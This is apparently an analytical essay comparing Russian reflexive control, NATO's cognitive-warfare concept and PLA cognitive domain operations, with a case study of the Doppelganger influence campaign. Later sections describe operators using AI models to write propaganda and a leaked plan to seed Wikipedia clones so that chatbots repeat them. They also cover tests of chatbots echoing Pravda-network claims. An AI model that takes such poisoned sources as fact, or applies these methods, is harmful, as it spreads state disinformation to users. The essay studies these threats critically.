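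The Chief Scientist's report covers research by NATO's Science and Technology Organization, and a disclaimer says the report does not represent the official position of NATO or any government. The report describes the studies as "purely defensive". However, the Chief Scientist, Steen Søndergaard, writes in the foreword that NATO must invest in its ability "to defend against and conduct" cognitive warfare. Outsiders cannot easily check which description fits the research better, because NATO has cleared only six of the twenty research activities for public release.

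The Cognitive Warfare Concept has more authority. NATO's Military Committee asked for it, and NATO Allied Command Transformation expected to deliver a final version by summer 2024. In July 2024 the command was still working on it with contributions from more than twenty member states, according to its *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* (2024). By September 2026 Tanna Krewson, the Concept's architect, and Peter Clarke, who helped write NATO's doctrine on strategic communications, could call it "recently approved" in Small Wars Journal's *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (2026). They complain that most NATO doctrine does not yet reflect it.

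### A new kind of war or a new name

The Concept defines cognitive warfare as "the fight for cognitive superiority". The fight involves military and non-military activities "designed to gain, maintain and protect cognitive advantage". An earlier draft had defined cognitive warfare as the activities themselves. Krewson and Clarke insist on the change, arguing that propaganda is to cognitive warfare what a torpedo is to submarine warfare. 360isr, in *Cognitive Warfare Is Something You Do*, rejects the new wording and still defines cognitive warfare as an activity.

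The dispute is partly about wording, since the approved definition still goes on to describe activities, but it affects any comparison with Russian concepts. If cognitive warfare is a permanent contest, its Russian counterpart is information confrontation rather than reflexive control, which is one method that a side may use within such a contest.

Krewson and Clarke also use a commander's purpose to determine whether an action belongs to the cognitive fight. A commander who destroys a bridge to cut a supply route may shake the local population's trust in its government, but only as a by-product. If he destroys the same bridge because of what its loss will mean to that population, he is acting in the cognitive fight. An outside observer has to know the commander's purpose to tell the two cases apart, and the same difficulty arises with claims of reflexive control.

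Critics find the term "cognitive warfare" too broad. ComplexDiscovery reports that Hamburg researchers Christoph Deppe and Gary Schaal criticized the NATO concept in 2024 for "conceptual stretching". Hoffman finds no common definition, and his own starting definition covers only messages and nonviolent methods. Krewson and Clarke's main example is a campaign that combines leaflets with heavy bombardment, so they and Hoffman differ on whether cognitive warfare can include bombardment. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports a US congressional committee's complaint that the Pentagon often conflates cognitive warfare with information operations, cyberwarfare and influence operations.

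The other common objection is that cognitive warfare is an old practice with a new name. In *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, Giordano (2026) replies that it is more than "PSYOPS [psychological operations] with better tools". Krewson and Clarke distinguish cognitive warfare from hybrid warfare, which describes how a state combines its instruments. In their example, an attacker uses hackers, proxies and economic pressure against a power network. The word "hybrid" describes that mixture but does not indicate whether the attacker wanted to disable the network or to destroy public confidence in the government.

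Du Cluzel's distinction between what people think and how they think is hard to defend. NATO already defines psychological operations as planned activities to influence perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, which covers much more than opinions. Hoffman also doubts that the distinction has much value. Scale and scope are a stronger reason to use "cognitive warfare" as a separate term, since phones and social media let a state reach whole populations continuously and in peacetime.

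### Cognitive domain operations in the PLA

*Cognitive Domain Operations* (2019), by Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, a RAND analyst who works from Chinese-language sources, traces the Chinese concept to a 2001 Pentagon report to Congress that divided war into physical, information and cognitive domains. By 2005 PLA writers were applying the idea to how commanders think in wartime. From about 2013 they worried that the United States would use social media to undermine Communist Party rule, as they believed it had done to other authoritarian governments in the Arab Spring. PLA writers soon saw that China could use the same tools, and they extended the concept to enemy populations in peacetime.

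Zeng Huafeng, a theorist at China's National University of Defense Technology, called the goal "mind superiority" (*zhinaoquan*), by analogy with superiority at sea and in the air. He proposed four ways to win it: manipulate perception through propaganda, cut people off from their historical memory, change how elites think, and take apart the symbols of national identity. None of these requires the planner to choose a particular decision for the opponent to make. Other PLA texts come closer to reflexive control. A 2013 teaching guide recommends planting false information in the enemy's systems so that its commanders give the wrong orders, and a 2011 article suggests imitating the voices of national leaders to mislead decision-makers.

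Before this, the PLA organised its influence work under the "three warfares", a mid-2000s concept covering psychological, public opinion and legal warfare. *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024) describes cognitive domain operations as an update of the three warfares for the age of AI. The newer concept also goes well beyond influence. PLA writers divide it into "reading", "controlling", "resembling" and "strengthening" the brain, and the last two refer to building better computers and improving the performance of China's own soldiers.

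The cognitive domain's official standing in the PLA is uncertain. Some PLA researchers call it the new focus of war, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga says this is not yet the PLA's official view. The PLA's 2011 dictionary does not define the related terms, which became popular only later. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, lists other new domains, including the deep sea and the polar regions.

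AI is more central to PLA writing than to the Russian texts of the 1990s. In 2019, staff of Base 311, the PLA's known unit for influence operations, proposed replacing manually run fake accounts with software that would write posts and choose when to publish them. PLA authors began to discuss ChatGPT in earnest in March 2023. They imagined networks of bots with personalities that could hold long conversations, and "precision cognitive attacks" tailored to individuals.

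There is less evidence of actual use. In February 2024 Beauchamp-Mustafaga had no direct evidence that the PLA was using generative AI for influence operations, although he judged it capable of this. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found procurement requests showing that the PLA wants to acquire technology to generate and detect deepfakes. In *The Brain Is Both the Target and the Weapon*, Krewson (2025) points to GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose leaked documents describe AI-written propaganda and profiles of more than 2,000 American political figures. She links the company to China's state security agencies, so the case provides little evidence about the PLA.

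In HSToday's *Cognitive Domain Operations and the Limits of ‘Mind Superiority’* (2026), Deimantas Steponavicius, a former British government official, questions whether "mind superiority" is possible. He compares the PLA's idea of a "belief architecture" with the filter in reflexive control. He argues that an attacker can supply information to the filter but cannot control what people think, because they keep meeting facts that do not fit what they have been led to believe. Taiwan's voters elected Lai Ching-te president in 2024 despite a Chinese campaign against him, and the Philippines confronted Beijing more openly while similar campaigns targeted it.

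These cases are evidence against total control, though a campaign can shift some votes and still lose an election. Steponavicius is less convincing when he argues that Soviet and Chinese theorists independently discovered the same object. The Chinese phrase *xinnian tixi* ordinarily means "belief system", but he translates it as "belief architecture", which brings it closer to his own theory of "Recognition Architecture". He also says that later analysts had to infer the filter from Soviet theory, but Colonel Leonenko used the term in 1995. To his credit, Steponavicius asks whether someone using any sufficiently ambitious framework would find such resemblances.

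His best illustration comes from a Chinese novel. In *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, the strategist Zhuge Liang has too few troops to hold a city, so he opens the gates and sits on the wall playing music. The enemy general, Sima Yi, knows he is cunning, suspects a trap and withdraws. Although fictional, the story fits the definition of reflexive control better than many real cases because Zhuge Liang knows who will make the decision, accurately judges Sima Yi's caution and uses it to bring about the retreat he intended.

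### Where the concepts differ

The table separates the two Russian concepts, because they resemble NATO's and China's in different ways.

| | Reflexive control | Information confrontation | Cognitive warfare (NATO) | Cognitive domain operations (PLA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the target? | A decision-maker, often a commander | Systems, armed forces, leaders and populations | Soldiers, civilians and institutions; also machines | Commanders and troops in war; whole societies in peacetime |
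| Does the planner fix the decision in advance? | Yes, by definition | Not necessarily | Not necessarily; the outcome may be unknown | In some wartime deception; seldom in work on public opinion |
| Whose conduct does it describe? | Mainly one's own, sometimes the enemy's | Mostly defence against the West | Mostly the enemy's, increasingly NATO's own | The United States' at first, then China's own |
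| Does it apply in peacetime? | Yes, though most military examples come from war | Yes, permanently | Yes | Yes |
| What does technology do? | Carries false data, but also helps the target detect it | Forms half of the concept | Extends reach and offers new targets | Generates, tailors and spreads content |

The main difference is that reflexive control requires the controller to choose in advance which decision the opponent should make. Cognitive warfare, according to the Chief Scientist's report, may aim to change behaviour "without necessarily knowing the outcome" and need not target specific audiences or objectives. In the example of the two mountain passes, side A has failed if B guards the southern pass. If a campaign has no intended outcome, an analyst has no such test for judging whether it succeeded or failed.

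The report is not entirely consistent on this point. It also includes a NATO workshop's description of cognitive warfare as changing behaviour to suit an adversary's political, social, economic or military objectives, which requires some idea of the intended result. NATO's category therefore seems wide enough to include reflexive control and much else, so evidence of cognitive warfare in this sense is not evidence of reflexive control.

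Two of Krewson's examples show the difference. After the chemical attack on Ghouta, in Syria, in August 2013, Russian media and diplomats spread doubts about who was responsible. President Barack Obama then backed away from air strikes and accepted a Russian-brokered deal. This case involved one decision-maker and one decision that Moscow clearly wanted. But Krewson does not show that the doubts changed Obama's mind, and Obama had other reasons to hesitate, including the British parliament's vote against taking part.

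The second example is the poisoning of the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in 2018. Krewson and Clarke describe how Russia put out dozens of incompatible explanations, which they believe were meant only to make the truth seem unknowable. This tactic resembles destructive reflexive control, which disrupts an opponent's judgement without steering it. It largely failed with governments, as almost thirty countries expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats and intelligence officers.

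NATO's concept is less new in its treatment of machines than it may appear. Krewson includes "machine cognition" among the targets, but Leonenko made a similar point about military sensors in the 1990s.

### The premise about Ukraine and NATO

Bugayova and Stepanenko (2025), in *A Primer on Russian Cognitive Warfare*, make the most direct link between the Russian and Western vocabularies. Writing for the Institute for the Study of War, they say that Russian cognitive warfare has its roots in reflexive control. As they understand it, the Kremlin tries to make its opponents accept Russian premises and then reason from them to decisions that favour Russia. Their example is Putin's claim about Ukraine's possible membership of NATO. Set out in full, with the third step supplied, the reasoning runs:

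1. In 2021, discussion of Ukraine's joining NATO posed an imminent danger to Russia.
2. Russia was therefore justified in invading.
3. Ukraine and NATO share the blame for the war, so a settlement must remove the danger.
4. Western governments should therefore press Ukraine for concessions and make some themselves.

Bugayova and Stepanenko reject the first step as false and advise Western governments to challenge such premises instead of rebutting individual falsehoods. This is sensible, because a government that argues only about the terms of a settlement may have accepted the premise without noticing. The middle of the chain is also weak, since a reader could accept that Russia felt threatened and still deny that this justified an invasion. Some people reach the fourth step without accepting the first, for instance because they fear a wider war.

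The example is incomplete as a case of reflexive control. Moscow openly demanded that NATO rule out enlargement, so the decision it wanted is clear, but the primer names no particular decision-maker here and shows no Russian model of how one thinks. A Western leader who agreed would also know that he was giving Moscow what it had asked for, which makes this look like ordinary diplomacy backed by force. And if Putin believes the premise himself, he is passing on his own view of the situation.

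Another of the primer's examples fits better. In the winter of 2023, Russia spread reports of a possible attack on Ukraine from Belarus and held small exercises near the border. According to the primer, Moscow probably wanted to pin Ukrainian forces in the north before Ukraine's summer counteroffensive. This example involves a specific decision by a specific military command, although the intention is again inferred.

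Elsewhere they say that Russia's primary objective is its opponents' inaction. Moscow only has to convince them that resisting it is "unnecessary, unjustified, or unwise", not that it is right. This is plausible, but it makes success easy to overstate, because governments often fail to act for reasons of their own. The authors do acknowledge that Russian operations often fail or backfire. For example, Russia could not hide its responsibility for the killings in Bucha in 2022, and the exposure seems to have increased Western military aid to Ukraine.

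### Mental warfare and mirror-imaging

Jānis Bērziņš, a researcher at Latvia's National Defence Academy, adds a newer Russian term, "mental warfare". A. M. Ilnitsky defined it in *Military Thought* in 2022 as a set of operations aimed at "occupying" an adversary's consciousness. These operations are meant to paralyse the adversary's will, demoralise its army and society, and erase its people's national identity. The methods include propaganda, cyberattacks, trade barriers and the closure of capital markets. Russian authors present mental warfare as something the West does to Russia.

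Bērziņš concludes that Russians call the practice reflexive control when Russia does it and mental warfare when the West does. The division is less neat in the earlier literature, where some Russian writers described the American Strategic Defense Initiative as reflexive control. Bērziņš's other distinction, by scale, works better. Reflexive control is an attempt to change how a person or group sees a situation, while mental warfare is supposed to change the values of a whole society. Mental warfare is therefore much closer to NATO's idea of cognitive warfare and to Zeng's four tactics than to Lefebvre's theory.

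This resemblance raises the charge of mirror-imaging, the error of assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. Each side has used the other's texts as a warning. The PLA took its idea of a cognitive domain from the Pentagon, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga found PLA authors who wrongly believed that a 2016 US Army manual was about seizing the advantage in that domain. In 2023 an article in *Military Thought* warned that Western governments were developing cognitive technologies to influence whole states. NATO's researchers justify their work by pointing to what Russia and China do.

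Russian suspicion of NATO has some basis. Bērziņš wrote in 2023 that no NATO or EU country was preparing to use cognitive warfare against others, but Krewson and Clarke now call for "persistent narrative offense" against adversaries. They would have NATO spread true information under its own name and deceive only enemy forces, and nothing in their proposal resembles a plan to erase Russia's national identity. They also concede that the evidence for influence operations of any kind is thin.

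The charge of mirror-imaging does not clear Russia or China either. An author who accuses the enemy of using a method may also be learning from it, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga warns that the PLA's habit of writing about foreign threats does not rule out offensive plans. He also cites an article on the equipment the PLA itself needed for cognitive domain operations, which engineers at Base 311 published in October 2018, a month before local elections in Taiwan. It named Facebook, Twitter and the messaging service LINE. Bērziņš says that Russia uses the tactics it attributes to the West, citing its interference in American elections. That interference shows that Russian operators tried to influence a foreign public, but not that they were following Ilnitsky or Lefebvre.

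## Doppelganger and AI-assisted operations, 2022 to 2026

Doppelganger is a Russian influence operation that began in 2022 and is named for its copies of real news sites. Leaks and an American investigation have exposed thousands of its internal files. Outsiders can therefore read some of the plans, whereas in most supposed cases of reflexive control they have had to guess what the planners wanted.

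Readers usually encounter the operation through a link in an advertisement or social media comment. The link leads through several redirects to an imitation of *Le Monde*, *Der Spiegel* or another well-known outlet, with an unusual web address ending such as .ltd or .foo. The article may say that Ukraine's leaders are corrupt or that sanctions on Russia hurt ordinary Europeans. EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger Hub* (2022), kept by the research group that first exposed the operation, describes Facebook accounts that each bought one advertisement before the operators abandoned them. The operators also blocked pages by location, so someone in France could not open a page meant for Germans. Much of the writing was poor. EDMO's *Confrontation with Russia leads to poverty* describes bots that used broken Latvian to demand respect for ice hockey players who had gone to a tournament in Russia.

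The Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm headed by Ilya Gambashidze, does much of this work with a partner company, Structura. Officials in Russia's Presidential Administration direct the work.

### The affidavit and the leaks

The US Justice Department set out the official case in September 2024, when it announced the seizure of 32 web domains. An FBI agent's affidavit alleged that the two firms and a third organisation, ANO Dialog, worked under the "direction and control" of the Presidential Administration, particularly its first deputy chief of staff, Sergei Kiriyenko. According to *‘Doppelgänger’*, an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW, the Kremlin financed the work, and the participants had strict objectives and performance reviews. The affidavit's allegations were unproven, but the Social Design Agency's own files soon supported them.

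More than 3,000 of those files reached the newspapers *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *Delfi Estonia* in 2024. In *Influence by Design*, Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025) compared 452 cartoons from the leak with pictures from 6,220 Doppelganger advertisements on Facebook and its sister platforms. Their software could recognise an image even after small changes, such as an added border. It matched 76 of the cartoons to 360 advertisements, a few of which ran on the day the cartoon was created. Since researchers had archived the advertisements independently, the match is strong evidence that the files are genuine and that the agency supplied the operation.

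A smaller leak followed in 2026. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*, identify a user called "Kristin Kiler" in the leaked chats as Sofia Zakharova, a senior official in the Presidential Administration. She handles funding, receives reports and waits for approval from "SVK", Kiriyenko's initials. Many of the files have no clear author, so some may come from the administration or elsewhere. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, used domain records to confirm the existence of 42 websites shown in the leaked screenshots.

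The 2026 files also link the agency to vandalism. One report describes how six operatives left pig heads outside mosques and Islamic centres around Paris in September 2025. A Serbian court later convicted three men, who had acted under the direction of Russian intelligence. The report ends, like a public relations firm's campaign report, with a long list of news articles about the attack.

The cloning of news sites continued after the sanctions and seizures. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes a wave between 7 and 9 October 2026, aimed at the American midterm elections, Israel's election and France's 2027 presidential race. More than 50 fake personas on X posted messages, and over 1,000 other accounts quoted these messages without comment under popular posts. Alethea estimates that the accounts produced at least 150,000 of these quote-posts, and that about 38,000 remained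 visible on 10 October after X had suspended accounts. Few real people engaged with the posts.

Alethea sells this kind of detection, so it has a commercial reason to find threats. Its report of low engagement runs against that interest, which makes it easier to trust. Alethea bases its attribution on a match with earlier methods and on technical details, such as two cloned French domains registered seven seconds apart. It concedes that commercial vendors sell parts of the same toolkit.

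### Writing, pictures and research

Doppelganger's cloned pages, bought advertisements and bots worked before generative AI was widely available, but AI has made the operation cheaper to run in several languages. In a May 2024 threat report, OpenAI described Doppelganger operators using its models to translate and edit articles, write headlines and generate comments in five European languages. Russian operators do not depend on American companies for AI models. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) cites a later OpenAI report that found Russian-linked operators using the Chinese model DeepSeek.

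The best study of how AI changes propaganda operations examines DC Weekly, a fake American news site founded by John Mark Dougan, a former US marine living in Russia. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2025) compared the site before and after September 2023, when it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from other outlets. After the switch, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment with American participants, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

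So the operators produced more without losing quality, at least by the low standard of the original site. The comparison cannot rule out that they changed something else at the same time. It also measures the reactions of people whom researchers asked to read the articles, and gives little evidence of how many others would have found them.

In the October 2026 wave, one set of posts used an AI-generated image of a donkey, the Democratic Party's symbol, tearing an Israeli flag. A leaked plan for a French project called "AI News" set a target of 90 video clips a month, each adapted for six platforms. The plan does not show how many clips the staff produced.

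A third use of AI is research. Political strategists use it to identify each country's most sensitive issues, according to *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for the Russian outlet *The Insider* based on hacked correspondence. The 2026 files describe a related system that would collect posts from 10,000 accounts of "opinion leaders", track which subjects were spreading and place 2,000 messages a month. Much of this is ordinary social media monitoring, which companies do for their brands.

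### Chatbots and search engines

The agency also wants to shape the sources that AI platforms use. The file translated in *Projects 2026*, on the Khodorkovsky blog, describes two "self-populating knowledge bases", in effect clones of Wikipedia, with more than 200,000 pages for Germany and 50,000 for Armenia. Every month, staff were to edit 100 articles in each, push the edited pages up the search results and "train" six AI platforms on them.

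The file does not explain what this training involves. An outside firm cannot retrain ChatGPT, but it can publish pages in the hope that a developer will collect them as training data or a chatbot will find them in a search. It can also paste articles into a chatbot, though this would do little to change the answers other people receive. Baker and Bengani found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, which the hosting provider suspended in June 2026.

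Research on another Russian operation gives some idea of whether such a plan could work. The Pravda network, which the French authorities call Portal Kombat, republishes Russian propaganda on a large number of websites in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread and found that they repeated the claims about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh, Voronovici and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, tested four chatbots and found that only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites.

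Part of the gap comes from the questions, because NewsGuard's test included leading questions and requests from users who wanted the false story, whereas a typical user asks something more neutral. The Harvard study attributes most references to Pravda sites to "data voids", subjects on which reputable outlets have published little, so a search finds mainly propaganda. This explanation is more convincing because it accounts for chatbots that handle well-known events correctly but fail on obscure ones. Developers have since replaced the models in both tests, so neither percentage is a good guide to the chatbots of late 2026.

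If data voids are the main problem, the Armenian project was better targeted than the German one. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Baker and Bengani that developers may have too few specialists in smaller languages to keep manipulated sources out of their training data. Google had already indexed the October 2026 articles, and Alethea warns that chatbots, especially Grok, might cite them.

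Colonel Leonenko had already treated computers as targets of reflexive control. But marketing firms also try to get their clients' pages into chatbot answers, and that practice can be explained without his theory.

### Weighing the effect

The agency measures its success in views, clicks and news coverage. In its report on a false story that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought property in Dubai for his mother, it claimed 86 million views, including 10 million from posts by 19 "project contractors". Views may come from bots or from people scrolling past.

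Records from outside the agency show a smaller audience. Bavarian intelligence obtained data from two Doppelganger servers, which recorded 828,842 clicks on 7,983 campaigns between May 2023 and July 2024, or about 100 clicks per campaign across several countries. The data do not cover the whole operation. Bouchaud and colleagues estimate that the agency's advertisements in the European Union drew more than 123,000 clicks after the EU imposed sanctions on it in July 2023, and earned Meta at least $338,000. Each click therefore cost roughly $2.75, including clicks by people who may have closed the page immediately.

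Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024) that the agency misled its clients in the Kremlin. Based on the 2024 leak, he concluded that it exaggerated its influence to keep its budget, and that Western governments and journalists helped by treating the campaign as a serious threat, since the agency could present each alarmed report as proof of success. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), which studies the leaked files, similarly finds that observers overestimated the campaign's impact and that the agency exploited Western countermeasures to strengthen its position. Bouchaud and colleagues also found that the agency closely followed press coverage and Meta's reports about itself.

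The 2026 files support part of Rid's argument. Zakharova's side did not trust its contractor. Gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* reports that after the 2024 leak, Zakharova drew up questions for Gambashidze that included whether he worked for a foreign intelligence service. But distrust over security does not show that she doubted his figures, and officials who report to Kiriyenko may also have wanted the numbers to look good.

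Lyndell judges that the team has had more failures than successes. Election results weakly support this judgment. Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, won decisively in June 2026 despite the agency's stories about him, and gnidaproject describes a failed plan to keep Viktor Orbán in power in Hungary.

The vandalism is harder to dismiss than the website campaign. Pamment told Laine and colleagues that the 2026 documents indicated "a pattern of reckless escalation", which is compatible with his low estimate of that campaign. If the client judges an agency by the number of news articles it generates, the agency has good reason to turn to attacks that newspapers will report, because few people read the cloned websites.

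### Zelensky's yacht

Some Western writers place these operations in the tradition of reflexive control. After the domain seizures, an article in The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, said that the disrupted campaign was part of "Reflexive Control" because Moscow wants Americans and their leaders to make decisions about Ukraine that favour Russia. The Institute for the Study of War's primer traces Russian cognitive warfare as a whole to the same theory. Till (2020) had applied the term to propaganda on social media two years before Doppelganger existed, in *Propaganda through ‘reflexive control’ and the mediated construction of reality*.

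The Cipher Brief's article cites no Russian document to connect the campaign with reflexive control, and it also applies the term to Vladimir Putin's threats and denials. It describes reflexive control as "undeterred by discovery", whereas Major General Ionov treated discovery as a risk. A propaganda story can survive exposure because some people enjoy repeating it or do not hear the correction, but then it doesn't work by deceiving a decision-maker about his situation.

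The false story of Zelensky's yacht is the most promising case to test, because it reached members of Congress. In late November 2023 the Russian newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* and DC Weekly reported that Zelensky had secretly acquired luxury yachts. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene shared the story. In December Senator JD Vance asked on a podcast whether Americans should lose benefits so that one of Zelensky's ministers could "buy a bigger yacht". Lyndell also lists Senator Thom Tillis among those who cited the story. But according to the BBC's December report, Tillis said that colleagues had worried about aid money being spent on yachts, and that Zelensky had put the idea to rest.

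The case meets the four conditions only in part:

- **Decision-maker.** Congress was debating aid to Ukraine, and both Greene and Vance had a vote.
- **Model of the filter.** A story about corruption suited Republicans who already distrusted Kyiv. No published file shows that anyone studied these politicians before planting it.
- **Decision fixed in advance.** Cutting Western support for Ukraine was a general aim of the Russian campaigns. No published plan ties this particular story to a vote.
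- **Information that leads to the decision.** Vance had said in February 2022 that he did not really care what happened to Ukraine. He did not need a yacht to oppose the aid.

Congress approved about $61 billion for Ukraine in April 2024, after months of delay due in large part to a dispute over the Mexican border. The story gave opponents of the aid a vivid talking point, but there is no good evidence that it changed any votes.

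It is also unclear who planted the story. Lyndell attributes it to Doppelganger because the agency kept reposts of the story, and attempts to debunk it, in a folder meant for the Presidential Administration that collected press coverage of "the work of the Doppelgänger group". Other researchers attribute DC Weekly to Storm-1516, a separate Russian operation that plants invented scandals through fake witnesses and obscure websites and then has influencers spread them. According to gnidaproject, Dougan ran Storm-1516's fake news sites from at least late 2023 to late 2024. The folder does not settle the question, because a contractor can collect coverage of someone else's work and even claim credit for it.

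The two operations may share a supervisor. EU DisinfoLab's archive, last updated in July 2025, cautioned that no verifiable evidence showed central coordination among these campaigns. The 2026 leak weakens that caution because it shows Zakharova receiving reports on stories that both gnidaproject and Bloomberg attribute to Storm-1516, including the one about the Dubai property. Her correspondent in those chats used the name "Edward Bernays", after the American pioneer of public relations, and gnidaproject thinks he was probably connected to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. That identification is still a guess, but if it is correct, the link to military theory becomes somewhat more plausible, because a GRU officer is more likely than a publicist to have read *Military Thought*.

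### Military theory or political marketing

Neither the translated *Projects 2026* file nor the passages quoted by Laine and colleagues and by Baker and Bengani mention Lefebvre or reflexive control. The leaked documents use the term "cognitive strikes". A planning text, dated May 2023 by its metadata, proposes deepening "internal contradictions" among Western elites and encouraging protests. This resembles what Chotikul called destructive reflexive control, but so does any attempt to stir up trouble in another country. These omissions do not prove that the planners made no use of reflexive control, because journalists have published only some of the files and people can use an idea without naming its author.

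Political marketing explains the files better. Cardiff University's *Putin’s ‘Little Grey Men’* (2024) places the agency among Russia's "political technologists", a profession that developed by managing elections in Russia. It estimates that the country has more than 500 of them, most working on commercial terms. They research a country's divisions, write a plan for exploiting them and compete for state contracts. Shomrim's *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe* describes the agency's long experience of political and public relations campaigns.

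This background fits the eight projects in the 2026 file, which set targets for output. A fake think tank, for example, was to produce 230 texts, 500 images and 300 social media posts a month. The file never names an official and the decision he should take. The Armenian media project comes closer, since according to another leaked document it should turn voters in the diaspora against Pashinyan. But election campaigns everywhere try to persuade voters to reject a candidate, though usually without posing as someone else.

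The two explanations can overlap. The Cardiff researchers connect political technology to "active measures", the old Soviet term for covert political influence, and a contractor paid by the article can still design a clever deception. One plan in the 2026 leak, dated September 2024, has much of the structure of reflexive control. The planners proposed desecrating a statue of Charles de Gaulle in Paris in the name of Ukrainian nationalists. They expected the police to catch the vandals, so they required recruits who believed they were working for a foundation run by Zelensky's wife. French investigators would then have questioned honest witnesses and concluded for themselves that Ukrainians were responsible. The published excerpts do not say what decision France was supposed to make next, and the attack apparently never happened.
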